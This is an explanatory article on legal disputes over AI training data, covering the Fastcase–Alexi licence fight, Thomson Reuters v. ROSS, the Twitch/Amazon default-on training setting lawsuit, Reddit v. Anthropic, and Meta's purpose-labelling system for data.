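Alexi then began to produce memos instantly, added a chat function, and eventually launched a subscription platform called Advanced Legal Reasoning. According to Fastcase, customers can ask the platform questions directly, have it draft arguments, letters and contract clauses, and click through to the full text of cases on Alexi's own site. This description is reported in LawSites' *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High-Stakes Fight* (2026), which relies on heavily redacted court filings.

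Fastcase merged with vLex, another legal research company, in 2023, and Clio, which sells software to law firms, bought vLex for about $1 billion in November 2025. Two weeks before the purchase closed, vLex sent Alexi a letter claiming a breach. Fastcase sued 30 days after the letter, on 26 November, and stopped the daily updates a week later. It alleges breach of contract, misuse of trade secrets and trademark infringement. According to LawFuel's *Clio's Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*, it also wants the court to order the destruction of trained data and model weights (the model's parameters). If the court agreed, models would be deleted at the request of a private company instead of the FTC.

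### What counts as internal research

Fastcase (2025) reads "internal research" as research that Alexi's staff lawyers do to prepare memos for clients. On this reading, Alexi exceeded the licence when customers began directing the research themselves, even though the software still runs on Alexi's servers.

Alexi replies that its research is internal in the ordinary sense of the word, because customers only type questions and read answers, and only Alexi's own tools query the Fastcase data. Alexi's *Opposition to Counter-Defendants' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) stresses that the agreement does not require humans to do the research. Alexi also argues that Fastcase knew what kind of company Alexi was. Two months before the agreement, Alexi's founder, Mark Doble, told Fastcase's founder, Ed Walters, that Alexi was "an AI company fully automating the production of legal research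 memoranda". Fastcase later gave Doble an award for advancing AI in law.

The format of the data Alexi licensed doesn't show whether customers were supposed to direct the searches. Alexi argues that it had no reason to license raw files unless software was going to read them, because its staff lawyers could have subscribed to Fastcase's website for $95 a month. But Fastcase accepts that Alexi used retrieval software from the beginning, which would also have needed the raw files.

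Both sides have trouble explaining the ban on commercial purposes. Fastcase accepts that Alexi could sell memos, so the ban can't mean that Alexi must never earn money from the data. Fastcase has to read it as allowing a paid memo but forbidding a paid chat, a distinction that is hard to derive from two words. Alexi reads it as a ban on reselling the data in bulk, and cites Fastcase's own drafter in support. But section 2.2 already forbids reselling, so on Alexi's reading the ban adds almost nothing.

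Fastcase has a stronger claim under the ban on competing. A lawyer who wants to know whether a landlord can keep a deposit may well ask Alexi instead of searching Fastcase. Displaying full opinions makes the two products more alike, although Alexi says that a Fastcase executive expressly allowed it. Alexi also argues that it never offered a database in which lawyers run their own keyword searches, that Fastcase had no AI that writes analysis, and that Fastcase has not shown that it lost a single subscriber.

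### The case so far

On 10 December 2025 Alexi asked for an emergency temporary restraining order to restore its access to the data while the case continued. Judge Richard Leon refused on 18 December because the harm Alexi predicted was "too speculative". LawSites' *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025) explains that he did not need to consider who was likely to win. He postponed a decision on a longer-lasting injunction.

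In its *Answer and Counterclaims* (2026), filed in January, Alexi accuses Fastcase, vLex and Clio of inventing the breach to get rid of a competitor. The agreement gave anyone who bought Alexi an option to purchase Fastcase's entire back catalogue of cases "with no restrictions". Alexi says that Clio came across this option while buying vLex, and that Walters then asked Doble to give it up for nothing and warned of trouble if he refused. The three companies deny that this is why the agreement ended, and argue that their motive is irrelevant if Alexi did break the agreement.

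Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on the contract claims. Fastcase has also sought judgment against Alexi's antitrust claims, according to MLex's *Fastcase moves for judgment against Alexi's US antitrust claims over AI research* (2026). Leon scheduled a hearing on the contract motions for 8 July 2026, and no ruling on them seems to have been published. He could decide much of the case without interpreting "internal research", because the agreement required 30 days' written notice of a breach and a chance to fix it, and Alexi says vLex's letter was too vague to show what needed fixing.

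### Old licences and new technology

The parties signed eleven months before ChatGPT appeared. The law firm Proskauer (2025) calls it an open question whether a court should read the licence narrowly, to exclude uses that nobody had in mind at the time. American courts have faced this problem whenever a new medium made old licences more valuable, and have developed two approaches.

Under the neutral approach, a court adopts the more reasonable reading of the licence's words, without favouring either party. In 1939 Igor Stravinsky licensed Disney to use *The Rite of Spring* in a motion picture, which became *Fantasia*. About fifty years later Disney sold the film on videocassette, and the music publisher Boosey & Hawkes, which had acquired Stravinsky's rights, sued. In *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998), the federal appeals court in New York held that the licence covered video. It reasoned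 that a film on cassette is still a motion picture, so it was up to Stravinsky to exclude later formats if he wanted to. The court also noted that a small market for watching films at home already existed in 1939.

Under the strict approach, a licence covers only uses that fall clearly within its words, and the owner keeps any doubtful ones. The federal appeals court in California leaned this way in *Cohen v. Paramount* (1988). Paramount had a 1969 licence to use a song in a film and show the film on television, and the court held that the licence did not cover videocassettes. The parties could not have had home video in mind in 1969, and the court thought a generous reading would defeat copyright law's aim of protecting authors.

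The neutral approach does not always favour the licensee. Kurt Vonnegut, William Styron and Robert B. Parker had given Random House the right to publish novels "in book form", and later licensed the e-book rights to a start-up, Rosetta Books. In *Random House v. Rosetta Books* (2001), a New York judge refused to stop Rosetta from selling the e-books, and the appeals court upheld the refusal in 2002. The judge followed the same approach as in the Disney case, but found that a "book" ordinarily meant printed pages and that the contracts dealt with other formats separately. Both rulings were preliminary, so neither settled who owned the e-book rights.

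The same reasoning applies to Alexi's licence, although it names a purpose rather than a medium. Fastcase alleges that Alexi used its data for both retrieval and training. In retrieval, software looks up relevant cases when a customer asks a question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Training uses the cases beforehand to build the model itself. Fastcase also objects to the display of full opinions.

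| Use of the data | Strict approach | Neutral approach |
|---|---|---|
| Software finds passages and staff lawyers write memos | Covered | Covered |
| Training a model that helps to write memos | Probably not covered, because "research" does not clearly include it | Probably covered, because Alexi does the training internally |
| Answering customers' questions in a chat | Not covered | Arguable, and the ban on competing may decide it |
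| Showing customers the full text of cases | Not covered | Probably not covered, unless Fastcase agreed to it |

Under the neutral approach, training is easier to defend than display because customers never see the training data, so training looks more internal. However, if the finished model powers a competing product, Fastcase can argue that Alexi trained it for a competitive purpose.

Leon has little reason to take the strict approach, which rests on copyright's policy of protecting authors. Nobody owns copyright in the text of American court decisions, and Fastcase is a company that drafted every term of the agreement, according to Alexi. Alexi can also argue that its use was less surprising than home video was in 1969, because Doble had described full automation in a message before Fastcase signed. But Doble did not mention a chat service or displaying cases to customers in that message.

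Proskauer advises companies to list each AI use they want to allow or forbid, such as training, fine-tuning and retrieval, instead of relying on general wording. This is good advice for new licences, but thousands of older ones will have no such list.

### Breaking a promise and exceeding a licence

Fastcase has not sued for copyright infringement, because copyright does not protect court decisions themselves. Where copyright does protect the data, the owner's infringement claim depends on whether the licensee exceeded the licence or only broke a contractual promise.

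Copyright gives the owner control over certain acts, mainly copying, adapting and distributing the work, and performing or displaying it in public. A licensee who copies the work in a way the licence doesn't permit infringes copyright, just as someone with no licence would, unless an exception applies. If a licensee breaks a promise about something copyright doesn't control, such as paying on time or keeping the price secret, that is only a breach of contract.

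Suppose a law firm subscribes to a database of case summaries, and the publisher owns the copyright in them. The licence lets the firm copy summaries for its clients' cases. The firm also promises not to help anyone build a rival database.

- The firm copies 2,000 summaries into a file and trains a model on them. This copying was not for a client's case, so the firm has exceeded its licence.
- The firm's lawyers read the summaries in the ordinary way, and then use what they have learned about the law to advise a rival database. They have copied nothing beyond what the licence allows, but they have broken the promise.

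The federal appeals court in California distinguished breaking a license term from infringing copyright in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010). The terms of the online game World of Warcraft banned bots, programs that play the game automatically. The court held that players who used a bot broke a promise but did not infringe copyright, because the ban had nothing to do with copying or any other act that copyright law reserves to the owner. Otherwise, a software company could have made breaking any of its rules copyright infringement.

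Because training involves copying, a restriction on it is more likely than a ban on bots to limit the licence itself, so that breaching it can infringe copyright. Drafters can make this clearer by writing "the customer may copy the summaries only for its clients' cases" instead of "the customer agrees not to train models". A copyright owner who registered the work in time can claim up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proving any loss, whereas a contract claim normally requires proof of loss. Copyright also binds people who never agreed to the contract.

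### How ROSS trained on Westlaw's summaries

ROSS Intelligence used copyrighted material from Westlaw, the legal database that Thomson Reuters owns, without a licence. Thomson Reuters had refused it one because ROSS was a competitor. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each decision. ROSS, founded by three computer science students from the University of Toronto, wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from court decisions. It already had about ten million decisions but lacked examples to teach the software which passages answer which questions.

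ROSS hired LegalEase, which had access to Westlaw, to write the examples (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*).

1. A drafter chose a headnote and turned it into a question.
2. The drafter added four to six passages from court decisions and labelled each as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The great ones were most often the passages that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
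3. LegalEase produced about 25,000 of these memos, which ROSS converted into a machine-readable format.
4. The software learned from the memos which kinds of passage respond well to which kinds of question.

The District of Delaware's 2025 opinion illustrates the copying with a headnote about copyright, which states that originality "means that the work was independently created and has some minimal degree of creativity". The matching question is whether originality means exactly that. The Supreme Court decision behind the headnote makes the same point in noticeably different words, so the question must have come from Westlaw.

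Thomson Reuters sued in 2020 for copyright infringement and for interfering with LegalEase's contract with Westlaw. The second claim is closer to the Fastcase case because LegalEase had accepted Westlaw's terms.

### The fair use rulings

Courts deciding whether copying is fair use weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market. A use with a new purpose or character is "transformative", which helps the defendant on the first factor.

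In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left the question for a jury. He postponed the trial two days before it was due to start, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, and in February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters instead. He compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and found that ROSS had infringed 2,243 of them. The second and third fair use factors favoured ROSS, because headnotes are not very creative and ROSS's users never saw them. The first factor went against ROSS because it had used the headnotes to build a rival to Westlaw. Bibas also found harm to Westlaw's market and to a potential market for AI training data. He added that "only non-generative AI is before me today", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*.

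On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld the ruling. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, it was the first US appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were original because editors chose which points to summarise, what to include and how to word it. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court calling ROSS's use "minimally transformative at best". Training was an intermediate step towards a service that did much the same job as Westlaw.

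Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine in its reasoning on originality. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect an expression if there are very few ways to express the idea. An editor who must state a legal rule accurately in a sentence or two has a limited choice of wording. This objection seems strongest for headnotes that stay close to the judge's words, but Bibas had excluded those by counting only headnotes whose wording differed clearly from the decision.

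### Generative models and the California rulings

Montgomery-Reeves wrote that ROSS's software "was not a generative AI" because it only returned passages that judges had already written. Given that distinction, the reasoning did not necessarily conflict with the two rulings that generative AI companies won in California in June 2025, in lawsuits by book authors.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use because the model learned from them to produce something different. He did not excuse Anthropic for keeping pirated books in a central library. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled the claims over those books for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but mainly because the authors offered too little evidence of harm to their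 sales. He said that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with books that compete with the originals.

The California judges also disagreed with Bibas about lost licence fees. He had counted harm to a potential market for training data against ROSS. Alsup and Chhabria held that if the training is transformative, authors cannot count the fees they might have charged for it as market harm, because otherwise every unlicensed use would cause harm by definition. Bibas's approach is much better for a company like Fastcase that sells data.

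A generative product that competes directly with its source falls between these cases. If Alexi had trained its model on Westlaw's headnotes, the model would write new analysis, as Claude does, but Alexi would sell it to the same lawyers for much the same purpose as Westlaw. Because the Third Circuit relied heavily on competition and similar purpose, Alexi would be at serious risk there even though its model is generative. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect tests of this reasoning almost immediately.

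### Fair use and a signed restriction

Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract. If the law firm with the 2,000 summaries showed that its training was fair use, it would defeat the publisher's copyright claim and avoid the large fixed damages. The publisher could still sue for breach of the agreement, and the price it charges others for training rights would help prove its loss.

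The firm might then argue that federal copyright law overrides the contract. Courts disagree about when it does. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a ban on commercial use of a database of telephone listings, although copyright did not protect the listings. In 2022 the appeals court in New York rejected a lyrics website's contract claim against Google because it was essentially a copyright claim. Fastcase's agreement looks more like the one in *ProCD*. Alexi negotiated it and paid for a regular supply of data, so the claim is about more than copying. But Proskauer treats it as an open question whether a company can enforce restrictions on training with public-domain text.

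Fair use also does not give anyone a right to receive data. Even if Alexi could legally train on every court decision in the country, Fastcase would not have to supply them once the agreement had lawfully ended. The decisions are public, so Alexi could collect them elsewhere, but replacing a daily feed would take time and money.

A developer that never signed a contract with the database is in a better position than one that did. It can rely on fair use for copyrighted data and needs no defence for public court decisions, provided it did not induce someone else to break a contract to get the material. ROSS had no agreement with Westlaw, but it got the headnotes through a company that did, so Thomson Reuters could add a claim for interference with contract.

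## Livestreams hosted on a platform and used for training: Twitch and Amazon

People who broadcast on Twitch, the livestreaming site that Amazon bought in 2014, can't negotiate its terms as Alexi could with Fastcase before signing, and Twitch can change those terms later. On 12 August 2026, Twitch changed its terms of service and privacy notice and added a setting, switched on for every channel, that allows Amazon to train generative AI on the channel's content. A streamer sued Twitch and Amazon eight days later.

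### What the streamer alleges

Warren Pandiscia of Connecticut has streamed LEGO building and video games for almost ten years and has just over 900 followers. According to The Next Web's *Twitch and Amazon face a class action over livestream AI training* (2026), he wants to represent every creator whose content Amazon used to train AI without consent. He alleges that Twitch and Amazon did this for more than two years before disclosing it. Neither company had answered by 24 August, and there seems to have been no public response or ruling since.

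His best evidence comes from Mike Minton, now Twitch's chief product officer. At an event in 2024, an interviewer asked Minton whether Amazon used Twitch to train AI models. "Yeah, for sure," he answered, adding that this had to respect user trust and privacy regulations, as TechSpot (2026) reports. He described the work as prototyping. When users asked in August 2026 whether Amazon had already trained on their content, he replied, "I don't actually know the answer to that question". Both answers could be true, since he might know about prototypes without knowing what went into Amazon's finished models.

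Pandiscia can't show that Amazon used any particular stream. He alleges that Twitch content is part of the "proprietary" data behind Nova Reel, Amazon's video generator. Amazon's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* mentions proprietary data sets but not Twitch, and puts the data behind each model at anywhere from thousands to trillions of data points. YouTube creators have sued separately over Nova Reel, and Amazon has called their allegations "entirely speculative", according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*. Amazon will probably make the same objection to Pandiscia, although Minton's 2024 answer helps him show that some training took place.

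### What the hosting licence allowed

Twitch needs a licence to show a stream because it has to copy the video to its servers, convert it for different screens and transmit it to viewers, and copyright gives the streamer control over all of this. Platforms usually draft the licence much more broadly than hosting requires, so that they don't have to ask again whenever they add a feature. Few users can bargain over it. Rijo (2026), in *Twitch and Amazon sued over 2 years of undisclosed AI training*, cites a French competition authority opinion that 80% of video creators have weak or very weak bargaining power against platforms.

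A partly Spanish copy of Twitch's terms from 2022, *Términos de servicio*, gives Twitch an "unrestricted, worldwide, irrevocable" right to use, adapt and create derivative works from users' content. Just before Twitch changed its terms in August, the streaming company WpStream argued in *Twitch’s terms of service never mention AI. Read them anyway* that this language already covered AI training. But by then the licence also had a sentence about its purpose, which Twitch rewrote in that change.

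| Subject | Before 12 August 2026 | From 12 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the licence | Twitch can use its rights "in connection with monetizing the Twitch Services" | Twitch can use its rights "in connection with Twitch and/or its affiliates' business" |
| Storage | No comparable wording, according to Pandiscia | By streaming, users are "directing Twitch to also cache and/or store" their content |
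| AI in the privacy notice | No mention of AI training among the listed uses, according to Pandiscia | Twitch uses information to improve technology, including AI, and to develop generative models |
| Information collected in the past | Twitch will not make its policies "less protective" of it without consent | The same promise |

The storage wording may have nothing to do with AI. US copyright law shields hosts from some liability for material they store "at the direction of a user", and the new sentence closely follows that phrase.

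Under the old terms, the licence for streams and recordings ended when the user deleted them or closed the account. The 2022 copy of those terms has exceptions for copies other users had made, for Twitch's promotional uses and for the time needed to clear backups, but none for training. If a streamer deleted a recording in 2025, Amazon almost certainly had no permission to copy it into a new training set the next year. It is less clear whether Amazon could keep using a model trained before the deletion, because it made its copies while the licence was in force, and the terms don't specify whether running a model counts as using the videos it was trained on.

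### Does a new clause prove that the old one was narrower?

Pandiscia argues that the amendments "are themselves evidence" that the earlier terms did not give the companies the rights they used. A company has little reason to widen a licence that already covers everything. Twitch could reply that companies often reword their terms to remove doubt, and that clearer wording doesn't change what the earlier terms meant.

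American courts have a practical reason to be wary of Pandiscia's argument. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove that the defendant was at fault, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make repairs. In *Pastor v. State Farm* (2007), the federal appeals court in Chicago applied the same reasoning to an insurer that had reworded its policy, since companies would leave unclear contracts alone if every clarification counted against them. The decision does not bind a court in California, and Twitch did more than clarify its terms when it replaced a phrase about its own services with one that covers all of Amazon's business.

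Still, the case should depend mainly on the old sentence, which has two plausible readings. Pandiscia reads it as limiting the licence to monetising Twitch. Twitch can read it as an example, included to tell users that the company may make money from their content. The history somewhat supports Twitch, because the 2022 copy has the same unrestricted grant and no sentence about monetising. Twitch added the sentence by October 2023, and if it had wanted to narrow its rights, it would probably have written "only". On Twitch's reading, though, the sentence adds almost nothing, and courts prefer readings that give every sentence some effect. They also tend to interpret unclear standard terms against the company that drafted them.

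The 2022 copy defines "Twitch" to include its affiliates. If that definition was still in force, Amazon already held the licence, and the only remaining question is purpose. Training a model to caption Twitch streams is obviously connected with making money from Twitch, but selling a video generator to Amazon's cloud customers is not, and Pandiscia has the better argument on that use.

*Twitch AI Training Setting Is On by Default* (2026), by LiveReacting, another streaming company, warns against assuming that the licence change was about AI. Twitch has not linked the two, and the terms still don't mention AI. The caution is fair, but whatever Twitch's motive, the new wording makes training for Amazon much easier to defend.

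### Four claims, none of them under copyright

Pandiscia's complaint has four counts.

- Breach of an implied contract, against Twitch only. This covers promises that a court infers from the parties' conduct, together with the duty not to undermine the benefit the other side expected from the deal. Courts are reluctant to infer a promise on a subject that the written contract already covers.
- Breach of the express contract, against both companies.
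- Unjust enrichment, also against both, in case the court finds that no contract governs the dispute.
- Breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, against both. This statute lets a plaintiff sue over business practices that break other laws, and Pandiscia relies partly on California's wiretapping statute.

Pandiscia makes no copyright claim because, he says, Twitch streams are not registered with the US Copyright Office. The owner of an American work generally has to register it before suing for infringement. Pandiscia could register his recordings now, but fixed damages are normally unavailable for infringement that began before registration. He would therefore have to prove his own loss, which would be small for a channel with 900 followers. Amazon would also argue fair use.

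Leaving copyright out makes the contract claim harder, because the old sentence described what Twitch *can* do with the content but did not promise that it would do nothing else. A company that copies beyond its licence normally infringes copyright, but it breaches the contract only if it also promised to stay within the licence. A court could infer such a promise from the sentence on monetising. The privacy notice's promise about information collected in the past is explicit, so it may be more useful if the court treats the notice as part of the contract.

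To show what the content is worth, Pandiscia cites Google's deal with the discussion site Reddit, reportedly worth $60 million a year for training on its posts. Between 3.2 million and 6.9 million people stream on Twitch each month, so the same sum split among them would be roughly $9 to $19 a year each, and hardly anyone would sue alone for that amount. Pandiscia also wants the court to order the companies to delete unlawfully obtained content and stop using models "to the extent derived" from it, which would cost Amazon far more if the content went into a major model.

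### Changing the terms for data a company already holds

In the 2022 copy, Twitch reserves the right to amend its terms by posting new ones, and treats continued use of the site as acceptance. Such clauses are common, but American courts don't always enforce them. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), the federal appeals court in California held that a telephone company could not bind a customer to new terms merely by posting them on its website, because customers have no duty to keep checking a contract for changes. In *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), the same court refused to hold delivery drivers to updated terms because Amazon had not shown that its email gave them adequate notice.

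Pandiscia alleges that Twitch sent no email and displayed no pop-up. Twitch's support account posted about the AI setting on X the day the setting appeared, but that post would not have told most users that the licence had also changed. The 2022 copy promised residents of South Korea advance notice of material changes, generally at least 30 days, which suggests that Twitch was able to give such notice.

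Suppose a potter streamed on Twitch for a year, left her recordings there and last logged in during 2024, before the new terms appeared. She has done nothing that could count as accepting them, so the old licence still applies to her recordings. A potter who streams every week and has read about the change is in a weaker position. By continuing to stream, she probably accepts the new terms for future streams, and Twitch will argue that she also accepts them for the recordings already on her channel. Neither potter has retroactively approved training that took place in 2025, unless the new terms clearly cover past use and she has validly agreed to that.

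The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has dealt with the same problem under its power over unfair and deceptive practices. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, promised in its privacy policy not to share customers' personal information without their explicit consent. It then rented the information to marketers and later rewrote the policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC alleged that renting the data broke the promise, and that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was also an unfair practice. The settlement required Gateway to get customers' express, affirmative consent before sharing data collected under the earlier policy, and to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

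In February 2024, FTC staff applied this reasoning to AI. They warned in a blog post that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. The post has no legal force, and the FTC has had new leadership since.

The Gateway case is a good match for Twitch's promise about information collected in the past. If the August notice allows Amazon to train on a stream from 2023 and the earlier notice did not, the new notice protects that stream less, and Twitch needed the streamer's consent. Twitch might answer that the earlier notice already let it share information with Amazon to improve both companies' products. eWeek's *Twitch AI Training Is On by Default* finds language of that kind in the current notice. The strength of that defence would depend on whether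 the language predates August and whether a reasonable streamer would have understood "improve" to include training a video generator.

### Consent by a setting that is already on

The new setting, "Training for Generative AI", covers streams, recordings, clips, the chat in the channel, and the text and pictures on its page. Turning it off stops only future training, and Twitch can still use AI for moderation, captions and recommendations. Engadget's *Twitch streamers can now refuse to let Amazon train its genAI models* quotes the company's explanation that letting individuals switch off safety tools would weaken protection for everyone else. That is a good reason for moderation but not for training, because leaving one channel out of Amazon's data doesn't affect other users.

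Minton gave a different reason for the default. "If it was opt-in, nobody would opt in," he told users in a live session. If he was even roughly right, most channels with the setting on belong to people who don't know about it or haven't got round to changing it. Amazon then gets their data without evidence that they agreed.

This would not be valid consent in Europe. Under the GDPR's preamble, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed this for pre-ticked boxes in *Planet49* (2019), a case about cookies. LiveReacting found the same AI wording in the British, German and French privacy notices, with no exception for those countries. Twitch presumably relies on legitimate interests there, which would give its users the same right to object that Meta's users have.

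American law has no general rule like this. Silence does not normally count as accepting an offer, but Twitch may not need streamers to accept anything new. If the old licence covered training, the setting gives streamers a choice that the contract never required. Otherwise, the setting can't supply permission from someone who has never seen it. The argument over the default therefore depends on the licence, at least for content uploaded before August.

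A default of "off" is commercially possible, depending on who wants the data. YouTube's *Your content & third-party training* describes a setting that lets outside companies train on a creator's videos. It is off until the creator turns it on and selects the companies, but it does not limit what Google, YouTube's owner, does with the same videos. Amazon owns Twitch as Google owns YouTube, and neither company applied the "off" default to its own training.

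Users have also reported that the Twitch setting came back on after they switched it off. Pandiscia repeats these reports in his complaint but does not establish that they are true. If they are, a streamer whose setting is on may have previously switched it off.

### Why a channel's setting cannot record a viewer's choice

The Twitch content that Amazon may use for training includes the messages viewers type beside a stream. According to Twitch's help page, when someone chats on another person's stream, the channel owner's "opt-out preferences govern".

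If Ana turns the setting off on her own account but chats on Ben's channel, where it is on, Amazon may train on her messages. If Ben turns his off and Ana turns hers back on, Amazon may not train on them. Her setting makes no difference, so nobody can tell from the system whether she agreed. Ben's setting records only what he wants, though hundreds of people who want different things may be chatting on his channel. Ana can keep her messages out only by not chatting there or by persuading Ben to turn his off.

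Twitch could fix much of this. Each message appears under its sender's username, so software could include a message in the training data only if both the sender and the channel's owner allowed it. Amazon would lose some messages from the middle of conversations, which would make the chat less useful for training, but it would respect Ana's choice.

Voices and faces are harder because a guest may talk on Ben's stream without having a Twitch account, and passers-by appear when he streams from the street. In the 2022 copy of the terms, streamers guarantee that they have obtained any necessary consent from other people whose voice or likeness they broadcast, and that Twitch and its sub-licensees may use these as the terms allow. Ben could not have asked a guest in 2024 to agree to AI training that he hadn't heard of himself. The guarantee helps Twitch shift blame to Ben if the guest complains,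 but it doesn't mean that the guest agreed.

Pandiscia argues that a channel-wide setting makes it impossible to get consent from everyone in a conversation. This matters to his wiretapping theory because California requires every party's consent to record a confidential communication. The theory is weak for public chat, which anyone can read. It would be stronger for private messages, but the setting does not list them among the content it covers.

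### What happened at Google, X, Adobe and LinkedIn

Other companies had already changed their terms or settings in similar ways.

| Company | Change | What came of the complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Google | In July 2023 it widened its privacy policy, so that it could use public information to train "AI models" and not only "language models" | Internet users sued that month. A judge dismissed their complaint in 2024, and the case went on as a copyright claim |
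| X | In September 2023 it added AI training to its privacy policy. In July 2024 users discovered a default-on setting for training its chatbot, Grok | Ireland's regulator went to court, and X agreed not to use posts it had collected from Europeans between May and August 2024. X wrote AI training into its user licence that November |
| Adobe | In June 2024 it required users of its design software to accept terms on how it could access their content | Artists protested. Within weeks Adobe issued new terms promising not to train generative AI on customers' files, except work submitted to its stock library |
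| LinkedIn | In September 2024 users found a default-on training setting before the company had updated its privacy policy | LinkedIn suspended training on British members' data after the UK regulator raised concerns. A US customer who alleged training on private messages dropped the suit within days. In November 2025 LinkedIn began training on European and British members' data, with an opt-out |

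Adobe's customers won the biggest concession. They pay for the software, many of them handle confidential work for clients, and competitors sell similar programs, so Adobe had a lot to lose if they left. Adobe also denied that it had ever planned to train on their files, so it gave up little by promising not to. By contrast, a streamer who left Twitch would lose her audience, just as a LinkedIn member who left would lose her contacts.

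The European regulators got companies to pause training, but LinkedIn's pause only delayed it. None of the American suits produced a ruling on whether a company may apply new terms to old data. The plaintiff in the LinkedIn suit had guessed wrong about what the company did with private messages, and LinkedIn's assurances ended the case. Pandiscia has a firmer starting point because Twitch has changed its licence and Minton has spoken publicly about the training.

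### Reddit v. Anthropic: a platform enforces its own terms

Platforms also use their terms against outside developers. Twitch's terms forbid users to access the site with scrapers and other automated tools. Pandiscia cites two such rules against Twitch itself, but this argument is weak because the rules restrict users, not the company. The rules do affect what streamers can reasonably expect, as Meta's ban on scraping did in the Cologne case.

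Reddit sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in a California state court in June 2025. It alleged that Anthropic had trained its models on Reddit posts without permission, and that Anthropic's bots had accessed the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputed the claims. Reddit's user agreement prohibits commercial use of its content without a separate deal like the one Google had signed. The claims included breach of contract, unjust enrichment and trespass on Reddit's servers, but not copyright infringement. Reddit's users own their posts and give Reddit only a non-exclusive licence, which does not allow it to sue others for infringement.

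Reddit and Pandiscia both rely on contract law because neither has a usable copyright claim, but Reddit can prove notice more easily. A commercial developer that knows a site's terms and keeps sending bots can hardly complain that nobody told it the rules, whereas most streamers in August did not know that the rules had changed. Reddit's users would gain little directly if Reddit won, because the company wants payment for access to their posts and they have no share in the contract it is enforcing.

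Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law displaced Reddit's claims, and Reddit asked the court to send it back to state court. Section 301 of the US Copyright Act overrides a state-law claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers, such as writing or video, and the right the plaintiff asserts is equivalent to one that copyright grants, such as the right to control copying. Congress wanted a single national system in which anyone may copy what copyright does not protect.

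Posts clearly meet the first condition, so the dispute is about equivalence. Reddit can argue that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only those who agree to it, as the court in *ProCD* reasoned about the telephone listings. Anthropic can answer that Reddit's terms apply to anyone who visits the site, so enforcing them would give Reddit something close to a copyright it doesn't own. The appeals court in New York took a similar view of the lyrics website's claim against Google.

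In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge Alsup, who later decided the *Bartz* case, dismissed X's contract claims against a company that scraped and sold public posts. He reasoned that X was trying to control copying of material that belonged to its users, many of whom wanted it to circulate, while keeping the legal protection that hosts get for what users post. On that reasoning, Reddit would do better with claims about something other than copying, such as the load that bots place on its servers, but those claims would bring in far less money than a licence fee.

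Copyright displacement threatens Pandiscia's case differently because he owns the copyright in his LEGO videos, so nobody can accuse him of inventing a private copyright over other people's work. But the Copyright Act displaces equivalent claims whether or not the owner has registered the work, and his unjust enrichment claim is close to a demand for payment for copying. His contract claims have better prospects in California, where the federal appeals court held in *Montz v. Pilgrim Films* (2011) that copyright did not displace a parapsychologist's claim that television producers had implicitly agreed to pay for his idea for a show. Pandiscia would have to identify a comparable promise from Twitch. The promise about information collected in the past is the safest choice, because it protects personal information and copyright gives no rights over that.

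## How developers keep data within its permitted purpose

Ana's choice about her Twitch messages could protect her only if the software that assembles Amazon's training data checked that choice before copying the messages. At a large company, the engineers who build a training set have often never read the terms under which colleagues collected the data. Some developers therefore attach the permitted purposes to the data in a form that software can check. Meta has described its version, Policy Zones, in unusual detail.

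### Labels that travel with the data

The older method is an access list, which names the people and programs that may open a data set but does not control what they do with the data. An engineer with permission to read a table of messages can save a summary of it in a new table, which has its own access list. Meta (2024) explains that with access lists, it had to store data for different purposes separately and audit each data set repeatedly, and that this stopped working once its purpose rules covered dozens of systems.

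Policy Zones uses information flow control, which restricts data wherever it moves rather than only in one location. Anything derived from restricted data must have restrictions at least as strict as the original's. Meta (2025) gives the example of Messenger delivery records, such as when a message arrived, which Meta uses to improve performance and detect abuse.

1. An engineer labels the data where they enter the system. The code that records delivery times attaches the label MESSAGING_DATA, and a central file lists the purposes that the label allows.
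2. Copies inherit the label. If someone tries to move the records into a table without it, the system blocks the transfer or offers to add the label.
3. Before a query runs, a program works out which tables it will read and write. A policy service then compares the purpose of the query with the label on every source, and one incompatible label is enough to stop it.
4. The service that controls access to the tables checks again. It looks for a signed token showing that the policy service has approved the whole flow.
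5. A training job must have a "model type", which records its business purpose, such as a spam filter for messages. The job takes on the labels of the data it reads, and so does the model it saves. If an engineer later uses that model as the starting point for another, the label carries over again.

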